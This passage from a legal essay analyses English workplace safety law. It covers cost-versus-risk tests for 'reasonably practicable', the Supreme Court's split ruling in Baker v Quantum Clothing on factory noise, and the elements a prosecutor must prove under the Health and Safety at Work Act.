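| They stop half the falls | 0.025 | £56,600 | 1.8 |
| They stop half, but careless tapping causes 0.015 extra deaths a year | 0.01 | £22,640 | 4.4 |

If the props stop every fall, they are worth more than they cost, and the owner should use them under either test. If they stop half the falls but also make miners careless, an inspector who applies a disproportion factor of 3 would accept the owner's refusal to use them, and a court following Lord Reid probably would too.

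The tests could give different answers if the props stop half the falls and do no harm. The cost is then 1.8 times the benefit, which is below the inspector's factor of 3, so the owner must pay. Lord Reid's test has no such threshold. A court might think it unreasonable to require the owner to spend £100,000 for a safety benefit worth £56,600, or it might decide that a risk to life justified the extra expense. But the ratio ranges from 0.9 to 4.4 depending only on what the props do, so a court that misjudged their effects could easily reach the wrong answer whichever test it used.

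### How often judges weigh costs

Gilles examined the leading English negligence and workplace cases from the 1930s to the mid-1960s in detail, and later cases more briefly. He gives no percentages, but he finds that judges routinely weigh the cost of precautions in workplace cases. In other cases, such as road accidents, they sometimes weigh cost and sometimes simply ask what a reasonable person would have done. He found no type of negligence case in which the law forbids judges to consider cost.

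Lord Reid had once seemed to want such a rule. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, he said that the difficulty of remedial measures should not count, and that a club that could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. Gilles searched two legal databases for later cases that discussed this idea and found none that said cost was irrelevant when the risk was substantial. Lord Reid weighed cost in *Marshall* and *Morris*, so his "whole circumstances" plainly included it.

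Judges are much less clear about how far the cost must exceed the benefit. They tend to mention disproportion when a statute says "reasonably practicable", but only occasionally in ordinary negligence cases. Even under a statute, their wording varies in strength. In *McCarthy v Coldair* (1951), an electrician fell when his ladder slipped on a semi-glazed factory floor. Lord Justice Denning said that posting a man at the foot of every ladder, however short, would be a burden "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Justice Hodson said an employer could escape liability if the risk was slight and the measures "out of all proportion". Denning readily found the factory liable, since somebody could have held this ladder or braced it with a heavy object.

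Gilles found no judge who said that a defendant should win because a precaution cost slightly more than it was worth. In his summary, negligence law requires people to take a precaution unless its burden "plainly outweighs the risk". A burden only slightly greater than the risk would not meet this standard, but the standard sounds less demanding than gross disproportion.

The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because claimants choose which precautions to argue about. Gilles notes that they avoid very expensive ones because they know the judge may weigh the cost. Defendants then argue that the proposed precaution would not have worked or would have caused other accidents, as Lord Reid said of the props. Judges therefore rarely have to decide what happens when an effective precaution costs only a little more than the harm it would prevent.

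## Baker v Quantum Clothing and the status of gross disproportion

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim by a knitting worker with damaged hearing, Lord Mance rejected the idea that an employer must show a substantial disproportion between cost and risk. If he was right, the gross disproportion test is wrong too. But he did not need to decide the point, because he had already found for the employers on another ground. The case was also a poor one for testing the point, because the disputed precaution, ear protectors, was cheap. The five judges argued mostly about whether an employer had to act on a risk that official guidance seemed to accept.

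### Noise in the knitting factories

Mrs Baker went to work at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, in 1971, when she was 15. Until 1989 the noise around her averaged 85 decibels or slightly more over an eight-hour day. The noise caused slight hearing loss and played a small part in her tinnitus. She sued Quantum Clothing, the successor to her employer, in negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required a factory to keep every workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge valued her injury at £5,000.

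Hers was one of seven test claims against four companies, Quantum, Pretty Polly, Guy Warwick and Meridian, the last of which belonged to the Courtaulds group. The textile industry apparently faced more than 4,000 such claims, according to Thompsons Solicitors' *Textile “low level” deafness test cases*. The other six claimants failed to prove that their work had damaged their hearing. This was difficult partly because the noise was only marginally above 85 decibels and the claimants were older, according to a Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives.

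Every extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so noise at 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of noise at 85, though it does not sound three times as loud.

In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice on noise (the Code), which an expert committee had prepared. It set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. Above that level, employers were to reduce the noise or, if they could not, provide ear protectors. The Code warned that some people are more susceptible than others, so keeping to the limit would not necessarily remove all risk. It did not estimate how many workers might lose hearing below 90 decibels, or how much they might lose.

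An international standard in 1975 and a British one in July 1976 set out methods for estimating this. In December 1982 somebody in Pretty Polly's work studies department used the international figures in a memorandum on the risk of hearing damage. The memorandum did not define "damage". The UK Supreme Court judgment reproduces the memorandum's percentages, some of which are below.

| Years of exposure | Risk at 80 decibels | Risk at 85 decibels | Risk at 90 decibels |
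|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| 40 | 0% | 10% | 21% |

On these figures, one worker in ten would suffer some damage after a working lifetime at 85 decibels, and one in five at the Code's limit. The trial judge found that a reasonable employer could not have refused to offer ear protection below 90 decibels because of cost or difficulty. Nobody challenged that finding on appeal.

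The official limit eventually changed because of European law. The European Commission proposed a threshold of 85 decibels in 1982, but withdrew the proposal in 1984 after strong opposition from industry. A milder directive in 1986 required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels, and workers to wear them above 90. The British regulations implementing it took effect on 1 January 1990. Mrs Baker's claim depended on whether her employer should have acted sooner.

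### When an employer may follow the rest of its industry

All the judges in *Baker* took the test for negligence from *Stokes v GKN* (1968). In that case, Mr Justice Swanwick asked what a reasonable and prudent employer would do, "taking positive thought for the safety of his workers". Such an employer weighs the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the expense and inconvenience of a precaution and how likely it is to work. Swanwick did not say that the expense had to be grossly disproportionate.

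He also said that an employer could follow a recognised practice that others had used for a substantial period in similar circumstances without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge showed the practice to be clearly bad. Where knowledge was developing, the employer had to keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knew more than average about a danger might have to take more than average precautions.

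This left a gap for practices that people knew were harmful but did not consider wrong. Mr Justice Mustill dealt with it in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a claim by shipyard workers who had lost their hearing. Leaving men in noisy yards without ear protection had never been free of mishap, yet even the workers' lawyers did not call it negligent before the mid-1930s. Mustill held that an industry may regard a risk as an inescapable part of the job, and that an employer is not liable for it until better knowledge, new technology or a change in social attitudes makes it one that the employer can and should prevent.

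He put that date at 1963 for shipyards. The government had just published *Noise and the Worker*, a booklet warning employers about deafness, and reasonably effective ear protectors were on sale. A suitable earplug had reached Britain in 1951, but he thought it too strict to expect every yard to find and adopt it immediately. He said an employer had to keep up to date, but a court should be slow to blame it "for not ploughing a lone furrow". He did not accept that an employer could escape liability merely by proving that its competitors were equally negligent.

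In *Baker*, Lord Dyson applied the same approach to official codes. Following a code will often be a defence to a negligence claim, but he said it will not be if, for example, heavy lobbying has weakened the code, the code has fallen behind the science, or workers, unions, employers and legislators have all become resigned to the danger. He found none of these faults in the 1972 Code.

### Three courts and four sets of dates

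The judges disagreed widely about when employers should have begun protecting workers from noise between 85 and 90 decibels.

| Court | Negligence, average employer | Negligence, better-informed employer | Section 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | January 1990 | January 1985 | Same dates as negligence |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 | January 1978 for all |
| Supreme Court, majority of three, 2011 | January 1990 | January 1985 | Same dates as negligence |
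| Supreme Court, two dissenting judges | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | 1978 for all |

The trial judge, Judge Inglis, held that an average employer could rely on the Code until the terms of the 1986 directive became generally known. That happened during a government consultation that ran from 1987 to mid-1988. He then allowed two years to put a protection programme into effect, and that period ended at the start of 1990.

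The Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was long enough. It also held that section 29 was stricter than negligence. It reached the much earlier date of January 1978 by working out what a diligent employer would have done. *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note from Old Square Chambers, where Mrs Baker's barrister practised, sets out the steps. The employer would have been considering the Code by mid-1973 and would have finished measuring its noise by mid-1974. From mid-1976 an expert could have used the new British Standard to tell it how many workers were at risk and how badly. It could then have bought and distributed ear protectors by January 1978. Twelve of Mrs Baker's 18 years of exposure came after that date, so the court awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000.

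The UK Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two and restored the trial judge's dates, so Mrs Baker lost her award. Woods (2011) wrote in *Case Comment* that the ruling effectively eliminated claims for exposure at these levels between 1978 and 1990. That is true for average employers, but a worker could still claim for exposure from 1985 against a company that knew more.

### Why two employers were liable from 1985

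Courtaulds and Pretty Polly faced the earlier date because they had looked into the problem. Courtaulds set up a noise committee, which first met in March 1983. In spring 1983 or earlier that year, its legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for anyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. The company had opposed the 1982 European proposal because of its cost, but had not claimed that such noise was harmless. Pretty Polly had its December 1982 memorandum. The trial judge found that both companies understood the risk by the beginning of 1983, and he gave them the same two years to act.

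Lord Mance thought this unfair because the science had barely changed since the early 1970s and neither company had discovered a fact that others lacked. They had only taken a known risk more seriously than their competitors. He complained that the judge was blaming them for ploughing a lone furrow but "not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson answered that an employer cannot keep relying on the official limit once it has concluded that the limit no longer protects its workers. The outcome followed Lord Dyson's view.

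Lord Dyson's reasoning is sound for Courtaulds, but the rule rewards ignorance. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, remarked that employers might do well to bury their heads in the sand. O'Leary was one of Mrs Baker's barristers, but the position of Guy Warwick supports him. No evidence showed that anybody at that company had heard of the Code, yet the company still got the later date that the Code made possible.

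A claimant also has to prove that the employer knew more than the average employer, which usually requires documents. St John's Buildings' *Briggs v RHM* reports that a judge declined to apply a threshold below 90 decibels because he had no evidence that the defendants had this greater knowledge. A company that never investigates its noise leaves little evidence of what it knew.

### Whether "safe" depends on what people knew

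Section 29 raised two questions: whether the workplace was safe and, if not, whether the employer could reasonably have made it so. All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the section covered noise from a factory's regular work, although Parliament had probably not thought about noise when it passed the Act. They disagreed about whether a court should judge safety by what was known at the time or by what is known now.

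Lady Justice Smith, who gave the main judgment in the Court of Appeal, held that what is objectively unsafe "cannot change with time". If 85 decibels had deafened a worker, her workplace was unsafe for her, whatever anyone believed in 1975. Smith relied on *Larner v British Steel* (1993), in which a structure with an undetected crack fell on a worker. In her view, an employer's ignorance matters only at the second stage, because nobody can reasonably take steps against a danger they could not have known about.

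Lord Mance replied that calling a place safe always involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A court that ignored the standards of the time would instead apply those in force at the time of trial. Lord Dyson pointed out that the Factories Act used "safe" as the opposite of "dangerous", and that courts had long treated a machine as dangerous only if injury was reasonably foreseeable. He also thought it unreasonable to expose employers to prosecution over dangers they could not have known about. Lord Saville agreed with both, and said the opposing view relied heavily on hindsight.

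Lord Kerr, dissenting, said that an unsafe place does not become safe because people believe it is, "however justified the belief". It was now beyond dispute that long exposure above 85 decibels damages the hearing of a substantial minority, so the court could recognise that the factory had been unsafe all along. Lord Clarke agreed, saying that Parliament had written the section to protect employees and that employers were better placed to investigate unknown dangers and insure against them. The words "reasonably practicable" already protected an employer that could not have known about the danger.

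An employer with no means of knowing about a danger would therefore escape liability on either view, but the views differ on who has to prove whether the danger could have been known. Suppose a glue used in the 1970s turns out to scar the lungs, and the surviving records do not show whether the trade could have known. The worker loses on the majority's view, because she must prove that the workplace was unsafe by the standards of the time, but wins on the minority's view, because the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

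The minority's reading is closer to ordinary English, in which "safe" describes the place rather than what people think of it. Lord Dyson's point about prosecution is weaker if ignorance can be a defence anyway, though the employer would then have to prove its ignorance. But all three judges in the majority relied on the standards of the time, so their reading of section 29 is binding. O'Leary notes that the decision overruled *Larner*, and he expected claimants to need evidence of past standards in many more cases. Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, saw possible consequences for other illnesses and other old statutes.

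### Whether an official code can make a risk acceptable

Lady Justice Smith accepted that following the Code could excuse an employer in negligence, but thought it could not do so under section 29. The section required employers to remove any risk unless the cost and difficulty of doing so substantially outweighed it, and she could not see how an official opinion that the risk was "acceptable" was relevant to that comparison. The Code could help an employer estimate the risk, but the employer still had to compare that risk with the price of ear protectors.

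Lord Dyson found this inconsistent. If the size of the risk matters, he said, an official statement that the risk is acceptable must matter too, because it is likely to be cogent evidence that the risk is minimal. Lord Mance added that the aim of weighing risk against cost is to identify what is acceptable at a particular time. He also doubted that an employer could have worked out from the statistics alone how far to reduce noise. The British Standard's tables suggested that 40 years' exposure raised the risk of a given hearing loss at age 60 by about 6% at 86 decibels, 5% at 85 and 4% at 84.

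Evidence of practice at the time also favoured the employers. An engineer who advised companies on noise had told all of them to work to a limit of 90 decibels until the mid-1980s or later, as had his colleagues. Inspectors concentrated on the many workers exposed to more than that. When an inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975, he made no recommendations. The experts had never known an employer to use the statistical tables to predict its own workers' hearing loss.

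Lord Kerr read the same Code as a warning. The minister's foreword had called it "a blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr said it was certainly not a blueprint for inaction. An employer that relied on the Code's limit also had to accept its statement that some workers might lose hearing below the limit. Employers could not have learned from the Code that the danger was small, because it gave no figures for it. From 1976 they could have calculated the figures themselves, as Judge Inglis did years later without difficulty. Lord Kerr was especially critical of the engineer, who admitted that he had advised companies on how to comply with the Code rather than on how to avoid foreseeable harm.

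The majority and the dissenters read the trial judge's main finding differently. He had said that long enough exposure to noise in the "high 80s" could be expected to cause significant hearing loss in a substantial minority of people. The dissenters took this to cover everything above 85 decibels. Lord Mance pointed out that Mrs Baker's exposure had not gone above about 86.

Lord Dyson was right that a code is relevant, but that does not mean an employer can rely on it alone. A code may set a limit for reasons that do not apply to every employer. An official report of 1975 supported keeping the 90-decibel limit partly because "limited resources" had to be concentrated on the workers at greatest risk. That is a good reason for inspectors to visit the loudest factories first, but a much weaker reason for a quieter factory to withhold ear protectors it could easily afford.

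On the other hand, Lord Kerr expected a great deal of small firms. Mustill had warned in *Thompson* that documents which look decisive at a trial were once part of "a flood of print" that no employer could read in full. Lord Kerr quoted this but thought the Code too plain for it to apply. His view is fair for the warning in the Code itself, but less fair for a technical standard that even specialist advisers did not use.

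### Whether the disproportion must be gross

The Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at least a substantial disproportion" between the burden of taking it and the risk. Old Square Chambers understood this to mean the gross disproportion required by *Edwards*. Since the risk was significant and ear protectors were neither difficult nor expensive to provide, the employers could not meet the test.

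Lord Kerr agreed that the employer must establish gross disproportion, and quoted Lord Justice Asquith's words about a risk that is insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Lord Clarke cited that passage with approval when he rejected the employers' defence.

Lord Mance disagreed in two sentences of paragraph 84. He called the requirement of substantial disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, under which the employer had only to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. He noted that Smith had taken the requirement from remarks in two cases older than *Marshall v Gotham*, in which the House of Lords had not used the word "gross".

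Lord Mance did not say what should replace gross disproportion. O'Leary reads the majority as still requiring the cost to be disproportionate, though not grossly so. That reading is sensible, since Lord Mance had just described a balance between the risk and the "proportionality" of the precautions. He never said that any excess of cost over benefit would be enough.

The objection that Parliament did not write "gross" is fair but limited, because "reasonably practicable" is too vague to apply without some explanation. Lord Mance himself quoted Lord Justice Jenkins's long definition with evident approval. Parliament also used the phrase again in 1961 and 1974, when *Edwards* was already well known, without excluding either Asquith's reading or *Marshall*, so its silence does not favour one case over the other.

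The choice of test did not affect the outcome of Mrs Baker's claim. The majority considered the workplace already safe, so the employer had nothing to justify. Given the risk the dissenters saw, cheap ear protectors were worth their cost under any test, and the word "gross" would have mattered only if they had cost more.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much more. If 100 workers spent 40 years at 85 decibels, ten of them would suffer damage on the Pretty Polly figures. If each injury is worth £5,000, like Mrs Baker's, protectors that prevented all ten would be worth £50,000.

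| Yearly cost of protection per worker | Cost over 40 years | Cost ÷ benefit | If any excess of cost is enough to refuse | If the excess must be gross (factor of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £40,000 | 0.8 | Must provide | Must provide |
| £25 | £100,000 | 2 | May refuse | Must provide |
| £50 | £200,000 | 4 | May refuse | May refuse |

Only in the middle row would the employer need to know whether Lord Mance or Lord Kerr was right.

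### How much authority paragraph 84 has

Lord Mance's remark about disproportion was obiter because he had already decided that Mrs Baker's workplace was safe by the standards of the time. He introduced his discussion of reasonable practicability by saying that the correctness of the Court of Appeal's approach did "not strictly arise".

It also did not clearly have majority support. Lord Dyson also said that the question did not arise. He then adopted Lord Mance's paragraphs 82 and 83, which concern the relevance of current standards and the broad reading in *Marshall*, but not paragraph 84. He repeated Smith's description of *Edwards* as the "classic exposition" of the phrase, although the passage he quoted was Lord Justice Tucker's, which does not mention gross disproportion.

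Lord Saville wrote only a short paragraph, allowing the appeal for the reasons given by Lord Mance and Lord Dyson. This general agreement is weak evidence that he rejected a test which only one of them had criticised. It arguably covers paragraph 84, but the two judges disagreed about Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, so he cannot have agreed with everything that both of them wrote.

One judge expressly rejected the gross disproportion test, two dissenting judges kept it, and the other two did not mention it. The dissenters' support is not binding either. The UK Supreme Court's official summary, which has no legal force, covers the ruling on current standards but not disproportion.

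A better argument against gross disproportion comes from the paragraphs that Lord Dyson did adopt. In paragraph 82 Lord Mance said that the criteria for reasonable practicability "very largely reflect" those for negligence. Lord Dyson identified two clear differences between section 29 and negligence, the burden of proof and the criminal penalty, but did not include a stricter balance of cost against risk. If the balance is nearly the same in both, and negligence does not require gross disproportion, it is hard to see why the statute should. This reasoning probably has majority support, but it too is obiter, and "very largely" leaves room for a difference.

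*Edwards* did not firmly settle the matter the other way either, since Lord Justice Asquith acknowledged that the evidence of risk and sacrifice was insufficient, and the court did not apply the test. A trial judge today has a well-known formula from the Court of Appeal and a critical remark from a more senior court, but neither comes from a case whose outcome depended on the word "gross".

### What happened after 2011

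Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor writing for safety professionals, welcomed Lord Mance's remark and argued that there was no basis "in law or logic" for requiring gross disproportion. They wanted criminal law to demand less of employers than civil law, because a crime should involve a more serious lapse. At the time, the Department for Transport valued preventing a death at £1.5 million. Elliott and Appleby suggested using that figure for civil liability and about £0.5 million for criminal guilt. An inspector who applied a disproportion factor of 3 to the Department's figure would expect an employer to spend up to £4.5 million, about nine times the criminal threshold they proposed.

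Part of their argument is that the prosecution must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt, so an employer could be guilty only if it failed to take a very cheap precaution. But as they say earlier in the article, the employer has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable, and need only do so on the balance of probabilities. Their other point, that a crime ought to require worse conduct than a civil wrong, is a reason for Parliament to change the law, but it does not show what "reasonably practicable" means now.

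The Court of Appeal soon considered *Baker* in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (2011), two appeals against convictions under the 1974 Act. It treated *Baker* as relevant to that Act, mainly on whether a risk must be foreseeable. Elliott and Appleby report that, on reasonable practicability, the court said only that it depends on all the circumstances, principally the degree of foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible injury and the implications of the suggested precautions. This seems closer to *Marshall* than to *Edwards*, but the court did not choose between them.

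Judges still rely on the older negligence cases. In 2026 the High Court decided test cases on hearing loss among former members of the armed forces. *Causation and quantum in MOD hearing loss claims* (Ruck Keene, 2026) reports that the litigation had grown to 10,440 claims. The court's judgment, which Open Court Data publishes, quotes Mustill's line between reasonably following the rest of the trade and failing to be sufficiently alert.

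HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation still treat gross disproportion as the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended new regulations to replace it, which would have been unnecessary if *Baker* had already removed it.

An employer that refuses a precaution costing twice its benefit can therefore cite Lord Mance, but it cannot count on winning. An inspector will probably apply *Edwards*, and a trial court could properly do the same. The question will probably stay open until Parliament or ministers change the test, or an appeal court hears a case in which the cost of an effective precaution exceeds its benefit, but not by much.

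## What the prosecution must prove first

Mrs Baker lost because the majority thought the factory where she worked had been safe, and a prosecution under the 1974 Act can fail at the same early stage. Before section 40 applies, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant owed the duty and exposed people to a material risk. Both are usually easy to prove when somebody has died at work. The courts have found it harder to decide whether the danger must also have been foreseeable.

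### Who owed the duty

Defendants rarely dispute that they owed a duty. Veal explains in *Controlled risks* that an employer cannot delegate its duties under sections 2 and 3, and that two companies can owe these duties at the same time for the same work.

Section 4 applies to whoever controls premises where other people's employees work, so the prosecution has to prove control. 2 Hare Court (2016), a barristers' chambers, notes that few cases depend on the meaning of control, probably because the courts have interpreted the word broadly.

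### Possible danger is enough

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), an inspection of two cooling towers on a museum building revealed the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. Nobody had caught the disease. The trustees appealed against their conviction under section 3, arguing that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public.

The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because "risk" ordinarily means a possibility of danger. Lord Justice Steyn added that section 3 would be much harder to enforce if inspectors had to prove actual danger. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* records the court's warning that such a requirement would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. The ruling makes sense for a duty meant to prevent harm, since inspectors would otherwise have to wait until the bacteria reached somebody.

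The Court of Appeal rejected the same argument in *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024). Exolum runs Britain's main fuel pipelines. In March 2018 it suspected a leak at a temporary clamp and sent workers to dig down to the clamp. Its policy was to reduce the pressure and replace the petrol with a less flammable fuel whenever it suspected a leak, but this time managers decided not to. Without the reduction in pressure, petrol would have shot from a hole at about 250 miles an hour.

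The clamp turned out to be dripping like a tap, and nobody was hurt. Exolum said the workers had faced only a hypothetical risk, or "a risk of a risk". The court replied that only chance had kept the leak from being larger. It also thought it irrelevant that senior managers had not expected a significant leak, because whether a foreseeable risk exists is an objective question. The convictions stood, but the court cut the fines from £2.3 million to £1.5 million.

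### Where likelihood counts

If a possibility of danger is enough at first, the law needs another way to protect an employer from blame for a freak accident. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a House of Lords case on section 4, Lord Goff treated the likelihood of injury as part of the risk that the court weighs against the sacrifice when the defendant tries to meet its burden under section 40. The defence had argued that premises are safe if they are unlikely to injure anyone who behaves as people can be expected to, which would have made likelihood part of what the prosecution had to prove.

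The Court of Appeal followed Lord Goff in *R v HTM* (2006). In January 2002 Fred Cook and John Crimmins were moving a mobile lighting tower at motorway roadworks. The accepted practice was to lower the lights first. The men left them raised, and the tower hit overhead power lines and electrocuted them both. Their employer, Hatton Traffic Management (HTM), had trained them to avoid this danger, and signs on the towers warned against it.

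The prosecution argued that foreseeability was irrelevant. It also relied on a 1999 regulation under which an employee's "act or default" gives the employer no defence. If both arguments had succeeded, HTM could hardly have used the men's behaviour to show that it had done enough.

CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a law firm's note on the ruling, explains why both failed. Lord Justice Latham said that a defendant trying to prove it did everything reasonably practicable must be free to present evidence of how likely the danger was to materialise. The regulation did not prevent this because it only removed defences, and the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" are part of the duty itself.

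The case then went to trial. According to CMS's *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined*, the judge accepted that the jury should consider four matters:

- whether there was an appreciable risk to employees
- how likely it was to materialise
- what the existing precautions did about it
- how effective and costly further precautions would be.

In February 2008 the jury unanimously acquitted HTM. CMS attributes the verdict to the men's inexplicable behaviour. An employer should expect workers to take shortcuts that make a job easier, but dragging a raised tower weighing three-quarters of a tonne was, if anything, harder than lowering it and driving it away.

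HTM's success does not protect employers from the consequences of ordinary carelessness. In *Polyflor v HSE*, a worker had broken his arm while clearing a blockage on a machine roller. Burges Salmon (2014) reports that the Court of Appeal expected an employer to control the risks created by a careless or even grossly careless employee.

### The prosecution need not identify the missing precaution

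HTM's first trial collapsed in 2007 because the judge agreed with the company that it was entitled to know which precautions the prosecution said it should have taken. In December 2008, ten months after HTM's acquittal, the House of Lords ruled in *R v Chargot* that the prosecution does not have to identify and prove specific failures under section 2 or 3.

Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp in January 2003 when it overturned and buried him under its load. Nobody saw the accident or could establish its cause. CMS's *R v Chargot* records that he was not wearing a seat belt, and that nobody had trained him or carried out a risk assessment. A jury convicted his employer, Chargot; another company on the project, Ruttle Contracting; and George Ruttle, a director of both.

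According to SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), the defence argued that the presumption of innocence required the prosecution to identify the acts and omissions that broke the duty, because otherwise the companies could not know what they had to answer. The Lords rejected this argument.

Lord Hope reasoned that sections 2 and 3 describe a result that the employer must achieve or prevent, without specifying how. The prosecution therefore has to prove only that the employer did not achieve or prevent it. Sections 4 to 6 instead list particular measures, so a prosecutor who alleges a breach of them must say what the defendant failed to do.

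The prosecution in Mr Riley's case would probably have failed if it had been required to prove that a particular omission overturned the truck. It only had to prove that he faced a risk while driving it.

When somebody has been hurt at work, Lord Hope said, the injury is itself evidence that the employer broke its duty. When nobody has been hurt, the prosecution needs more evidence, because it must identify the risk and prove how the employer broke its duty. In *Exolum*, for example, experts explained how a clamp's seal could fail during digging and how a jet of petrol could ignite. Lord Hope accepted that pointing to an injury may not be enough. Under section 3, the prosecution may also have to show how the defendant's business was liable to affect the victim.

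The prosecution can describe the risk quite broadly. HSE's *Drafting informations* tells staff that the charge must identify the risk, and gives the example from *Chargot* of the risks of operating dumper trucks. A defendant who reads such a charge knows which activity was dangerous, but not which precaution the prosecution thinks was missing. HSE partly solves this problem by advising prosecutors to present evidence of the available precautions before the defence case begins, though they do not have to do this to prove the offence.

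### Everyday risks

Lord Hope limited the duty to material risks and said that the law did not aim to create an environment entirely free of risk. He gave the risk in *R v Porter*, which the Court of Appeal had decided seven months earlier, as an example of one outside the duty.

In July 2004, a three-year-old boy at a private school hurt his head on a flight of playground steps while the only teacher on duty was supervising the upper playground. He would normally have recovered, but in hospital he caught MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists many antibiotics, and died. A jury convicted the headmaster under section 3 of exposing the boy to the risk of falling.

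The Estates Gazette law report describes the evidence in the headmaster's favour. Nobody had recorded an accident on the steps in his 29 years at the school, although countless children must have used them unsupervised, and nobody could fault how the steps were built.

In *Regina v Porter*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the evidence did not show a real risk of the kind the Act covers. Lord Justice Moses said no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones. A jury must consider the relevant factors, and an important one is the absence of any accident in conditions that recur every day. If a risk is part of everyday life, that also helps to show whether the defendant's business exposed anyone to it. If the business did not, the jury need not consider what precautions were reasonably practicable.

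The ruling is hard to explain by foreseeability, because any parent or teacher can foresee that a small child may fall on steps. In effect, the court decided that a school does not expose a child to a risk, in the Act's sense, merely by having ordinary steps. A broken handrail might have changed the outcome.

### Whether the danger must be foreseeable

Lord Hope described a material risk as one that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Defendants could read this to mean that the prosecution also had to prove that the risk was foreseeable.

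The Court of Appeal rejected that reading a year later in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), in a judgment given by Lord Justice Dyson. A nine-year-old boy had leaned through a 160-millimetre gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the inside. The gate opened and crushed him against its pillar. EGS had installed the electrical parts. Its director said he had expected a much smaller gap and had no part in the design change that created the larger one. He had seen the gap but had not recognised the hazard.

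The trial judge stopped the section 3 charge against EGS because he thought the prosecution could not prove that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal ordered the trial to resume. In its view, the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was neither trivial nor fanciful. A danger can exist even if nobody has noticed it, so foreseeability mattered only if EGS later tried to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

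In *Baker*, a majority that included the same judge, by then Lord Dyson, held that the safety of a workplace depends on what people could foresee. The Court of Appeal then had to decide whether this applied to the 1974 Act in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (2011). Each company was appealing against convictions over a worker's death.

At Tangerine's sweet factory, a worker reached into a machine to remove trays and clear one of its regular blockages. The machine restarted and asphyxiated him. Veolia's workers were collecting litter beside a dual carriageway, with one walking on the verge and another following in a van. When the van pulled partly into the road to pass a post, a lorry hit it and pushed it into the man on foot.

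*Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) sets out the defences of Tangerine and Veolia. Tangerine said the real risk was that a worker would inexplicably ignore his instructions to isolate the machine, which it could not have foreseen. Veolia said the danger came from bad driving by a member of the public, which it could not control.

Lord Justice Hughes accepted that *Baker* applied and that foreseeability helps to determine whether a material risk exists, but this did not help either company. The prosecution has to show only that there was a foreseeable danger of injury, not that the accident itself was foreseeable. Anyone could foresee that moving machinery might trap a worker, or that a vehicle might hit somebody working beside a fast road. Lord Justice Hughes said the Act imposes "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious", according to The In-House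 Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*.

The court also rejected a separate test of whether a risk "derived" from the defendant's activities. Veolia had sent the men to work beside the traffic, so the risk came from its business even if another driver caused the crash. The prosecution does not have to prove that the employer caused the injury. The judge considers causation when setting the sentence.

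After *Tangerine*, the prosecution probably has to prove that some danger was foreseeable. Suppose a new type of battery explodes in a warehouse, and experts disagree about whether anybody could have foreseen it. Under *EGS*, the prosecution could use the explosion to prove there was a risk, and the warehouse owner would then have to show that it could not have foreseen the danger. Under *Tangerine*, a jury that is unsure whether the danger was foreseeable can acquit before it reaches section 40. But Hughes called foreseeability "part of the enquiry", which does not clearly make it a separate element of the offence. Under HSE's *Evidential stage*, staff should now consider whether some danger was foreseeable before they approve a prosecution.

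### Whether the prosecution's task is too easy

Critics argue that the defendant has to prove nearly the whole case. Sarah Murray, a solicitor quoted by SHP after *Chargot*, thought that hindsight and the burden of proof stacked the odds against businesses. HSM's *Can you defend an HSE prosecution?*, a trade magazine article, argues that prosecutors can use an accident merely as an example of what could go wrong and add a long list of minor failings.

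However, Lord Hope regarded materiality as a real limit, and the headmaster in *Porter* was cleared because of it. The In-House Lawyer described *Tangerine*'s treatment of foreseeability as a slight shift towards defendants.

The outcomes give each side some support. The table includes *R v Electricity North West*, a 2018 appeal about a power worker's fatal fall.

| Case | Harm | Did the prosecution prove a material risk? | Outcome |
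|---|---|---|---|
| *Science Museum* | None | Yes | Conviction stood |
| *HTM* | Two deaths | Unknown | Jury acquitted |
| *Porter* | Child died after a fall | No | Appeal court quashed the conviction |
| *Chargot* | One death | Yes | Convictions stood |
| *EGS* | One death | Left to the jury | Trial resumed |
| *Tangerine* | One death | Yes | Conviction stood |
| *Veolia* | One death, one injury | Yes | Convictions stood |
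| *Electricity North West* | One death | Probably not, on the trial judge's view | Jury acquitted under section 2 |
| *Exolum* | None | Yes | Convictions stood |

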